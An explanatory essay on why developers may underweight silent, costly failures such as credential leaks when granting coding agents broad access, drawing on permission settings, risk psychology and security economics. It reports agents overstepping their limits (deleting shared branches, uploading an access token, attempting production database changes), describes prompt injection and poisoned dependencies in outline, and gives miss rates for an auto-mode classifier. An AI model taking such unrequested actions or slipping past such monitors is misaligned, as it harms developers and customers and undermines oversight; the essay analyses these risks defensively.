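# How Developers Misjudge the Tail Risks of Autonomous Agent Access

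## What coding agents can reach and how they fail

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can also run commands, read and edit files, install packages and call online services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers give these agents wide access to their machines because an agent that has to ask permission at every step saves them little time. A developer whose agent deletes the wrong folder usually finds out within minutes. But if the agent sends a stored password to a stranger, the developer may learn of it months later from somebody else, or never. Developers may therefore give too little weight to the failures they don't see. Testing this requires specifying which kinds of failure and misjudgment are meant, and what the agent can access.

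### What an agent can reach

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program carries out the action on the developer's machine and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next action. A request such as "make the failing test pass" can take dozens of these rounds. The program normally runs under the developer's user account, so the agent can do whatever the developer can unless something restricts its access. Anthropic warns in its security documentation that a shell command the developer approves can write anywhere the user account can.

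The account an agent runs under can open the current project's files, and usually other projects, private documents and configuration as well. These files include credentials such as passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings that let a program use a private or paid service). The account can also use the network to fetch web pages or upload files, and with the stored credentials it can often get into a company's servers and databases. Anthropic publishes a list of actions that Claude Code blocks by default when software reviews the agent's work in place of a person. The list includes deployments to production (the live system that customers use), mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to access permissions, and writing a live credential to a file.

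Agents also install packages from registries such as npm, the public libraries of reusable code on which most software depends. Once installed, a package can run code with the developer's permissions. A poisoned dependency, a third-party package with hidden malicious code, can therefore do damage without any further mistake by the agent.

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may try to finish the task in a way the user would not approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. It may misjudge how far an action extends, and treat a shared resource as a test copy. It may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. The fourth reason is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent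 will read, such as a file or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the developer's.

Anthropic gives more mundane examples from its own incident log, none of which involved an attacker. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server, a second uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

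### The settings that limit it

A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description of it, such as "Run the test suite". The developer can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again about commands that begin the same way. The last answer creates an allow-rule, a setting that approves a class of actions in advance. Claude Code saves the rule in the project and applies it to every later session there.

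Developers can also write allow-rules by hand, where small differences in wording matter. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while one for `git *` covers every command of the version-control program Git, including the one that uploads files to a server. A developer who writes the broader rule to avoid one annoying prompt also approves uploads for months to come.

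The permission mode determines what happens when no rule applies. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires the developer's approval for everything except reading. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the developer's place. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so developers who want to approve each command themselves have to choose Manual mode. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts or the classifier. Anthropic states that this mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and recommends it only inside isolated environments.

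Claude Code keeps one check on destructive commands on by default, even in bypass mode. If it recognises that a command would delete the home directory or the whole disk, it asks for approval, and refuses if nobody answers. No similar default check stops a command that would send the contents of the home directory to an outside server. This is probably because of a technical difficulty rather than the designers' neglect of silent failures. A program can recognise the deletion of a home directory from the text of the command, but an upload of secrets looks much like any other upload. Auto mode, in which a model judges the command against the user's request, does have rules against sending sensitive data outside.

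A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around commands while they run, regardless of what anyone has approved. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets the technical limits and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask before crossing them. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine have no network access and can write only inside the current project. Codex's version of bypass mode is a full-access setting with neither sandbox nor approvals, which OpenAI marks as not recommended. OpenAI reports that for its own work it requires the sandbox and lets Codex connect only to expected destinations unless someone approves a new one.

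Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. It limits writing to the project and a few other folders, and limits connections to approved hosts. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, and that no built-in list hides credentials from them. Protection against leaks therefore depends almost entirely on the network restrictions. If a developer greatly loosens these, perhaps because a build tool kept failing, most of the protection against theft is lost, though most of the protection against deletion remains.

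In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) went through the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that gave them little visibility into or control over what it approved. Anthropic's change of default has moved many people from prompts to automatic review.

### Noticing a failure and undoing it

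Whether a developer notices a failure is separate from whether anyone can undo it. A failure is visible if the developer is likely to notice it soon after it happens, and silent if the developer is unlikely to notice it or notices only long afterwards. It is recoverable if someone can undo it without much effort or expense, for instance from a backup. People tend to confuse the two properties, thinking of a deletion as a nuisance that they'll notice and repair and of a leak as a hidden disaster. The invented cases below cover all four combinations.

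| | Recoverable | Irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The agent publishes an API key by mistake. The developer sees it at once and revokes the key before anyone uses it. | The agent deletes a customer database. The team goes to the backup and discovers that it has not worked for months. |
| Silent | The agent switches off a security test. A colleague finds the change half a year later and restores the test; nobody had exploited the gap. | A poisoned dependency copies private customer records to an outsider. Nobody at the company notices. |

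A deletion can do more harm than a leak, contrary to the usual picture. The deletion without a working backup may well be the worst event in the table for a small firm, and it is easy to see. The leaked key takes its owner ten minutes to deal with. Developers who fear deletion more than leaks are not necessarily misjudging the risk, because they may be thinking of the database and not of a folder that Git can restore.

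In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners treat reversibility as a separate consideration when they decide on a permission. The agents' makers also take reversibility into account. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files when it starts in a folder under version control, and read-only access otherwise. Claude Code's auto mode lets most edits inside the project through without the classifier because, Anthropic says, the developer can review them in version control. Git can restore committed work, but not untracked files or a database elsewhere.

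In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 74% of respondents said they review the agent's changes by hand and 67% said they check its reasoning or logs, but only 26% of those who answered the questions on oversight said they watch which files the agent reads. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how much people check. The habits they describe are much better suited to catching bad edits, which a reviewer will see in the changed files, than stolen credentials. Stealing a credential changes no files, and any trace it leaves is in a log of commands or connections. OpenAI lets developers export such a log from Codex, including approvals and what each tool returned, but the export is off by default.

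A failure's detection probability is the chance that the person who allowed the failure will notice it once it has happened. It depends on the tools and habits in place as well as the type of failure. For example, a team that logs every outgoing connection can detect some leaks that a team without those logs would miss.

The two properties are distinct, but they affect each other over time. Revoking a stolen key helps only until the thief has used it, and it does not recover data the thief has already copied. Backups also expire. A failure that would have taken ten minutes to fix on the day it happened can become irrecoverable because nobody knew about it.

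### A small chance of a large loss

The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by its cost. Tail risk is the risk of a rare outcome so costly that it makes up much of the expected loss. In a hypothetical example, each working session with an agent carries a 1% chance of a deletion that costs $500 to fix and a 0.01% chance of a leak that costs $1 million.

- Deletion: 0.01 × $500 = $5 per session
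- Leak: 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100 per session

The leak is a hundred times rarer than a deletion, but it accounts for $100 of the $105 total expected loss. A developer who worried only about deletions would overlook about 95% of that loss.

Experience would not help that developer much. Over 200 sessions, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, while the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. If the developer would notice only one leak in ten, the chance of having noticed one falls to about 0.2%. So after 200 sessions, most developers have seen a deletion or two, but almost none have seen a leak. Even after 10,000 sessions, a developer has a 37% chance of having had no leak.

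The result in this example depends heavily on the leak's probability, which is very hard to know. If it were 1 in 200,000 sessions instead of 1 in 10,000, the leak's expected loss would be $5, the same as the deletion's. Both probabilities feel like "almost never", and no single developer could tell them apart from experience. The claim that developers underweight leaks therefore needs an estimate of that probability to support it.

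Expected loss is only a starting point because it treats one loss of $1 million as equal to 2,000 losses of $500, though a small company might survive all the smaller losses but not the single large one. The leak therefore ranks higher for anyone who would bear its full cost.

### Three ways to misjudge

A developer who turns on bypass mode on a laptop full of live credentials appears to be misjudging tail risk. The mistake could lie in any of three places, and each would take different evidence to detect.

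A developer may rank severity wrongly, believing that a stolen key matters less than a lost afternoon of work. To show this, a researcher would have to compare the developer's ranking with the actual costs of such failures. The comparison needs specific cases, because leaking a key to the customer database is several orders of magnitude worse than leaking a key to an empty test account. Cost records are also incomplete, because they omit failures that nobody discovered.

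A developer may instead know how bad a leak would be but misjudge its probability. Checking that estimate requires the number of leaks per thousand sessions for a given agent with given settings, and leaks that nobody notices are hard to count. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested auto mode's classifier. Its test set of 52 real overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it excluded actions that nobody noticed. To test for data leaks, Anthropic used 1,000 artificial attempts. The classifier, an earlier version than today's, let through 17% of the real overeager actions and 5.7% of the artificial leaks. These figures measure how often the classifier misses a dangerous action once an agent attempts one. To estimate the probability of a leak, a developer also needs to know how often agents attempt such actions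 in ordinary use.

The developer may also have judged severity and probability soundly but failed to act on that judgement. Testing for this means comparing the developer's stated beliefs with the price of a precaution. In the invented example, a precaution that removed the risk of a leak would be worth up to $100 a session, and one that halved it would be worth up to $50. A developer with those beliefs who declines a $2 precaution is acting against them, but declining a $300 precaution is consistent with them, however reckless it looks from outside. The failure to act is therefore harder to establish than it first appears, because a researcher has to know how much time and convenience the developer would have lost by using the safer setting.

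Approvals alone don't show which of these errors a developer made, or whether they made one at all. A developer may click "yes" because they think leaks are trivial, because they think leaks never happen, because they dread leaks but have a deadline, or because they checked the command and found it harmless. Drawing on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that designers should not treat it as a preference. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different from what they expected. That is a mistake about what the prompt covered, and it reveals little about how the person weighs risk. To tell the errors apart, a study would need at least to ask each developer how severe and how likely they think the harm from a particular action is, and record whether they approve that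 action.

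## Psychological theories of risk and what they predict

Some psychological theories of risk address how bad people think a harm would be, others how likely they think it is, and others what they do about it. Availability is a theory of how people estimate frequency. The psychometric paradigm, in which people rate hazards on numerical scales, deals with what makes a hazard feel risky. Normalization of deviance describes how an organisation comes to treat warning signs as routine. These theories come from studies of words, diseases, power stations and a space shuttle, so any prediction about coding agents is an inference from that work.

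### Availability

People rarely have statistics when they judge how common something is. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often go by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the participants chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly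 chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write the names down, recalled an average of about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no obvious precedent, people try to imagine a story that leads to it, and judge it very unlikely if no plausible story occurs to them. They also suggested that people in a conflict find their opponent's plans harder to imagine than their own, and so expect too little initiative from the opponent. They did not test either idea, but both are relevant to leaks, many of which require an attacker. Any developer can picture an agent running the wrong delete command, but it takes more knowledge to picture a stranger hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read while fixing a bug.

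*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the best-known application of availability to real hazards. Its experiments covered 41 causes of death, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease and broad categories such as "all disease". In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes. They chose the more common cause in each pair and estimated how many times more common it was. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Asthma killed about 900 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but the students' average estimate was 1.5 times as many.

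In a later experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. One group learned beforehand that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table gives some of that group's estimates, averaged with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
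| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |

The table needs its last column because the students made two kinds of error. They generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and they also judged some causes too high or too low relative to that tendency. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to the general tendency and measured how far each cause lay from it. The students' estimate for homicide was too low, but it was about twice what they typically gave for a cause that common. Their estimate for diabetes was a third of what was typical for its frequency. The causes above the curve tended to be sensational, while those below it tended to be what the researchers called "quiet killers".

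The researchers suspected that news coverage was partly responsible. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. Explaining the bias to a new group of students and asking them to avoid it did not improve their answers.

Developers remember deletions and probably tell colleagues about them, but they can't remember or discuss a leak they never detected. The availability heuristic therefore predicts that they will underestimate the likelihood of undetected leaks compared with equally common deletions.

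Even so, a developer who has to estimate the absolute frequency of a very rare leak might give a number that is too high, as the students did for nearly all of the rarest causes of death. The students even put smallpox at 88 deaths a year. The opposite can happen when people learn about rare events from experience rather than from stated odds, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap.

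Evidence for the well-known claim that people overestimate sensational causes of death is also mixed. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested the claim statistically, which the original researchers had not done, and compared their American data with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. In the American data, people did overestimate dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. The German and Swiss data favoured no such effect, and so did the three datasets combined, by a factor of about seven. Pachur compared the rank order of the causes, so the analysis could have missed some errors in the size of people's estimates. The media gave dramatic deaths too much coverage in all three countries, but people's estimates did not consistently show the same bias.

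The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur concludes that people still use remembered examples, but may discount the ones they know only from the media. If developers do the same, a headline about stolen credentials will affect them less than a theft at a friend's company.

This refinement strengthens the prediction about silent leaks. Newspapers may not report a death from diabetes, but the family knows about it and officials record it. An undetected leak doesn't appear in the news or official records, and colleagues don't tell each other about it. Neglect of silent leaks could therefore be worse than any found in the causes-of-death studies, though those studies cannot show how much worse. Availability also predicts that developers who know a victim will give higher estimates than those who have only read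 about such cases.

### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

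One group of participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice the risk. Another group scored the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was acceptable, and rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
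- whether death or injury is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows the risk
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings are correlated. In the 2013 data, hazards with delayed effects tended to be poorly understood by the people exposed to them (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match), and people tended to dread hazards they considered deadly (0.75). Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such correlations, and found two. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it seems catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and high on "unknown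 risk" if it is new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. In later work, including a 1987 article by Slovic, the dread factor included lack of control, and the unknown factor included harms that people cannot observe.

A silent leak would probably score high on unknown risk, since its effects are delayed and hard to observe. Popular writers on risk often infer that people fear such hazards more. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people tend to be more afraid of risks that are hard to understand, and even more afraid if those risks are invisible. If so, developers should fear silent failures more than visible ones, which seems to be the opposite of what availability predicts.

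But hazards that score high on the unknown factor do not necessarily seem riskier. The average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber publish allow a rough check. X-rays are invisible, and participants rated their harm as more delayed than that of any other item, but gave them a risk score of only 20. Food colouring, whose risks they considered least known to the people exposed, scored 17. Handguns, whose dangers are immediate and familiar, had the highest score, 77. Nuclear power came second with 64. Its effects are delayed, but it also had the highest dread rating.

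In these averages across all 30 items, perceived risk has a correlation of about 0.7 with dread, −0.5 with delay, and −0.6 with being unknown to the people exposed. Participants therefore saw the less observable hazards as less risky, partly because they also considered them less deadly. If the fatality rating is held constant, both negative correlations shrink to between −0.2 and 0.2. Thirty items provide only weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that people fear a harm more because it is delayed or unfamiliar. The results fit Fox-Glassman and Weber's finding that dread had even more influence in 2013 than in 1978.

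The psychometric prediction for developers therefore depends on how much dread a failure causes. A theft of customer records may well cause a lot, because it harms many people at once and nobody can retrieve the data. The leak of a key to an empty test account should cause little. Developers may dread losing a production database even though the loss is immediate and easy to understand. To measure this dread, a researcher would have to adapt the scales, since several of them refer to death.

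The psychometric method may explain why people can fear a hazard they rarely think about. Participants receive a list of hazards and have to think about each one. A permission prompt offers no such list, and a description such as "Run the test suite" doesn't suggest credential theft. A developer could rate credential theft as terrifying in a survey, yet not think of it while approving commands. In that case, the psychometric paradigm would describe the survey answer and availability would describe the approvals.

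Fear may also have little effect on what people do about a risk. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) treated how people perceive risks and what makes them protect themselves against rare, severe losses as separate questions. In the 1978 ratings, participants wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups). In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Their participants rated handguns as the greatest risk but, on average, considered the current risk about acceptable. That average may hide strong disagreement between people who wanted handguns to be much safer and people who would have accepted more risk.

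Elke Weber and other colleagues had earlier proposed a simple model of how perceived risk enters a decision:

risk taking = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* measures how much the person dislikes risk. Under this model, a developer who sees leaks as very risky can still choose bypass mode if the time it saves seems valuable enough. Ratings of fear measure only one term of the equation, so they cannot predict the choice alone.

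### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the widespread view that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule.

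Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and they found more in the following years. The design did not allow for such damage. Vaughan describes how the engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analysed it, and concluded that the joint still had enough margin for the risk to be acceptable. The shuttle then flew again and came back safely, which seemed to prove them right. Over time they came to expect the damage, and it alarmed them less. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly.

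Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for demonstrating prompt injection attacks, applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, and that they relax human oversight because nothing went wrong last time. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

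Rehberger's description is plausible, but a silent leak differs from the O-ring damage. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, and its engineers saw the damaged seals but misread the warning. A developer whose agent has sent a key to a stranger may get no warning at all. If developers in that position grow careless, a run of apparent successes is the cause, which is a simpler process than the one Vaughan describes. NASA needed to interpret its evidence better, whereas the developer first needs some evidence, such as a log of outgoing connections.

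Apparent success is also much weaker evidence when failures are hard to notice. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a failure happens in 1 session in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If they would notice every failure, 100 sessions without one should raise the odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of 2.7. If they would notice only one failure in ten, 100 sessions with no noticed failures should raise those odds by a factor of only 1.1. A developer who sees no failures in 100 sessions is therefore mistaken to feel as reassured about leaks as about deletions.

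Vaughan's account fits better where the agent does something visibly wrong and no harm seems to follow, as with the uploaded access token in Anthropic's incident log. An agent opening a credentials file for no good reason is a warning sign similar to a scorched O-ring. A developer who sees it may investigate, find no sign of theft, and decide that agents sometimes do this. After the fifth time, they may stop investigating. The same can happen with small deletions if the developer gets used to restoring files from Git. Availability would instead predict that frequent small deletions keep the danger of deletion in mind.

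Vaughan was also writing about an organisation with engineers, contractors and formal reviews before every launch, whereas a freelancer who switches on bypass mode has no review process to weaken. The closer parallel is a company that starts with a permission prompt for every command, adds allow-rules as people complain, and eventually permits bypass mode on machines with live credentials. Each step looks reasonable given how the last one went.

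This theory predicts that developers will give agents wider access as uneventful sessions accumulate. A serious deletion may interrupt this process, since somebody has to explain it, but an undetected leak will not.

### Comparing the predictions

All of these theories can explain why a developer who calls leaks very serious still approves a risky command, so that behavior would not help decide between them. The developer may think a leak is unlikely (availability), see a large benefit in the command (the psychometric paradigm), or have grown used to the risk after months of apparently safe use (normalization of deviance). The developer might also have little to lose because a leak would harm customers instead, in which case no psychological theory is needed. More useful evidence would be developers' estimates of how often leaks and deletions happen, in cases where the true frequencies are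 known, or records of how the same developers' permission settings change over many months.

| Theory | Stated fear | Estimated probability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | No direct prediction, though failures that people remember may worry them more | Too low for silent leaks compared with equally common deletions; higher among developers who know a victim | More precautions against deletions than against leaks with the same expected loss |
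| Psychometric paradigm | High for failures that seem catastrophic or uncontrollable, such as a theft of customer records; silence alone adds little | No direct prediction | Depends on the perceived benefit of access as well as on fear, so a frightened developer may still approve |
| Normalization of deviance | Declines for irregularities that have become familiar; may stay high for leaks in the abstract | Declines as irregularities pass without apparent harm | Access widens over time; a serious visible failure may reverse this, but an undetected leak does not |

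## Who pays for each kind of failure

Developers may give leaks little thought because most of the harm falls on other people. When an agent deletes a developer's work, the developer spends the afternoon restoring it, whereas a leak of customer records mostly hurts the customers and the employer. A developer who knew the exact odds of each failure might therefore still guard against deletions first, and could approve a risky command without misjudging the risk.

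### The cost of following security advice

In the best-known argument of this kind, *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Cormac Herley (2009) argued that ordinary computer users are usually right to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm they suffer from attacks.

One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into entering their passwords. Security specialists advised users to check a site's web address before logging in. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and assumed that each victim would waste 10 hours dealing with the consequences.

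- Average time lost to phishing: 0.0037 × 600 minutes = 2.22 minutes per user per year
- Time spent checking addresses, at one minute a day: 365 minutes per user per year

Users would therefore spend 164 times as much time following the advice as they lose to phishing, even if the advice worked every time. It would be worth following only if it took less than about 0.36 seconds a day.

Phishing victims could lose money as well as time, but they bore little of the financial loss themselves. Herley estimated phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user, and found that banks generally refunded their customers. Federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the theft within two days of discovering it, even if they had been careless.

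Developers can make the same calculation about permission prompts. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". If a session has 60 prompts and each takes 10 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes 10 minutes, or $10 of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

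In the invented example from the opening section, deletions cost an average of $5 a session and leaks cost $100. A developer who bore all these losses should read the prompts if doing so would prevent about a tenth of them. Herley's arithmetic supports ignoring advice much less here, because a $1 million leak is so much worse than 10 hours of tidying up. The case for ignoring the prompts depends on the other half of Herley's argument, that somebody else bears the loss.

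Herley's argument has another weakness when failures are silent. He admitted that nobody knew how many accounts were broken into because of weak passwords, but still argued that users understood the risks better than specialists did. Part of his evidence was that most users ignored password advice without apparent harm. That is reasonable evidence about thefts that customers notice on their bank statements, but not about leaks that nobody notices.

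### When the person in control does not pay

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore reviewed research on how externalities affect computer security and argued that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers from the failure.

An example from the economist Hal Varian closely resembles the choice between guarding against deletions and guarding against leaks. A sensible consumer might pay $20 for software that stops a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not for software that stops a virus from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website. Around 2000, most viruses were of the second kind, and Varian thought this helped explain why people spent so little on protection.

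Anderson and Moore also compared American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction, unless they could show the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to British bank staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries' banks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

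A developer may be in a similar position to those bank staff. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of a deletion but only 1% of the cost of a $1 million leak.

- Deletion: $5 per session, as before
- Leak, developer's share: 0.0001 × $10,000 = $1 per session
- Leak, everyone else's share: 0.0001 × $990,000 = $99 per session

Guarding against deletions first is correct for this developer but wrong for the employer and its customers. The developer can also reasonably decline a $2 precaution that would prevent every leak, because they bear only 1% of the losses from leaks and would save just $1.

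The 1% is invented, but a share that small could plausibly arise. Suppose the company notices one leak in five and traces half of those to the developer who approved the command, and that the blame costs the developer $100,000 in future earnings. The developer's expected cost per leak is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $10,000. If the company noticed only one leak in fifty, the cost would fall to $1,000, or 10 cents a session. The less often leaks are noticed, the less they cost the developer and the harder they are to remember, so incentives and availability predict much the same neglect.

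The ranking also depends on who pays for deletions. An employee who spends an afternoon restoring files usually gets paid for the afternoon. If the employee bears only a tenth of the cost, deletions cost them 50 cents a session, and the leak, at $1, is again the bigger risk. With these figures, putting deletions first makes sense only if the developer's share of the cost of a leak is less than a twentieth of their share of the cost of a deletion. A gap that large seems plausible, since a deletion is embarrassing and easy to trace, but it is an assumption.

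### What fewer interruptions are worth

Prompts take time to read, and they also leave the agent idle until somebody answers. Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for merging into a project).

Anthropic published the figure in an article defending its decision to make auto mode the default, and the article gives no method or comparison group. The users had also chosen auto mode themselves. People who give agents large, well-defined tasks have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, and they might have submitted more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. The true effect of switching could be well below 25%, though removing dozens of interruptions a day very likely has some effect.

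Even a smaller gain could outweigh a good deal of risk. If a session normally produces $200 worth of work, a 25% gain is worth $50 and a 5% gain is worth $10. The prompts would have to prevent nearly half of the $105 expected loss from deletions and leaks to justify giving up $50, but developers approve almost every prompt they see. An employer that bore the full loss might therefore also want fewer prompts, particularly if something else checked the commands. Anthropic says auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do. If so, developers who switch to it aren't giving up safety for speed. Bypass mode has no such check, and the 25% figure does not measure its benefits.

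Developers can misjudge the benefits too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. The tools were from early 2025, and today's agents are far more capable, but the developers were still wrong about the direction of the effect.

### Do owners grant less access?

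If incentives explain why developers neglect leaks, founders and sole owners should be more careful than employees, because they bear more of the loss. But owners also keep the profit from faster work, so they might reasonably turn off prompts that prevent few leaks. Their losses are also limited. The founder of a company worth $200,000 may lose the company in a $1 million leak, but customers will bear much of the rest. The founder's expected loss is still $20 a session, compared with the employee's $1, so founders should be much more willing to pay for cheap precautions against leaks, such as keeping live credentials away from the agent.

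The prediction about owners remains untested. Two surveys reached many owners and other developers, but their published results do not compare the two groups. About a third of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed were freelance or independent, and 43% were industry developers or interns, but the researchers do not report approval habits separately for these groups. In Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* (2026), founders and chief technology officers were the largest group, at 23%. Of the respondents who used agents, a quarter gave them full autonomy, but the companies do not say how many of those were founders.

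Less direct evidence is mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. This can still fit the incentive account, even though people own their personal projects, because a hobby project may contain nothing worth stealing and an employer can fire a careless developer.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers how accountable they felt for various tasks and what they did and did not want AI to do. Those who felt more accountable for a task were somewhat less willing to let AI carry it out, even subject to their approval (an odds ratio of 0.82, where 1 means no difference). The effect on their willingness to let AI go ahead without approval, which is closer to auto mode or bypass mode, was not statistically significant (0.91). Both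 estimates are in the direction the incentive account predicts, but they give it modest support at best. Feeling accountable is different from suffering the consequences of a failure, and the developers were describing what they would accept rather than their actual settings.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about seven types of action and found that 65 who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the types without close review more often than other developers did. If developers weighed the total harm, one would expect the reverse. The result fits the incentive account if patients or the public would bear most of the harm, but it could also mean that developers have grown used to the risk. Developers do not feel entirely safe from blame, since 46% in the same survey worried that others would hold them responsible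 for code they did not fully understand.

### Whether people choose well when they know the odds

The incentive account assumes that developers know roughly how likely a leak is. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people make good security decisions when they know the odds and stand to lose their own money. They recruited 150 people online to use a simulated bank account, from which participants could keep up to $5, and warned them that a program might "hack" and empty it.

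The researchers told each participant the chance of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of hacks that two-factor authentication, an extra login step that uses a code sent by text message, would prevent (50% or 90%). Participants then chose whether to turn it on. The correct choice was to turn it on if the money it would save on average was more than the value of the time it would take, and to leave it off if it was less.

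In the first round, 48% of participants chose correctly, about the same as chance. In a second round, 58% did. Participants responded to the odds, and more of them chose correctly when the risk was high. At the highest risk, the codes were always worth using, and 63% chose correctly in the first round. At the lowest risk, the codes were never worth the time, and only 33% correctly declined them.

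These results fit poorly with Herley's argument, because many people chose badly even when they were shown the odds. They also fit poorly with the view that people simply neglect small risks, since most participants facing the smallest risk protected themselves too much. But a 1% chance of losing $5 is very different from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, and developers aren't shown the odds of a leak.

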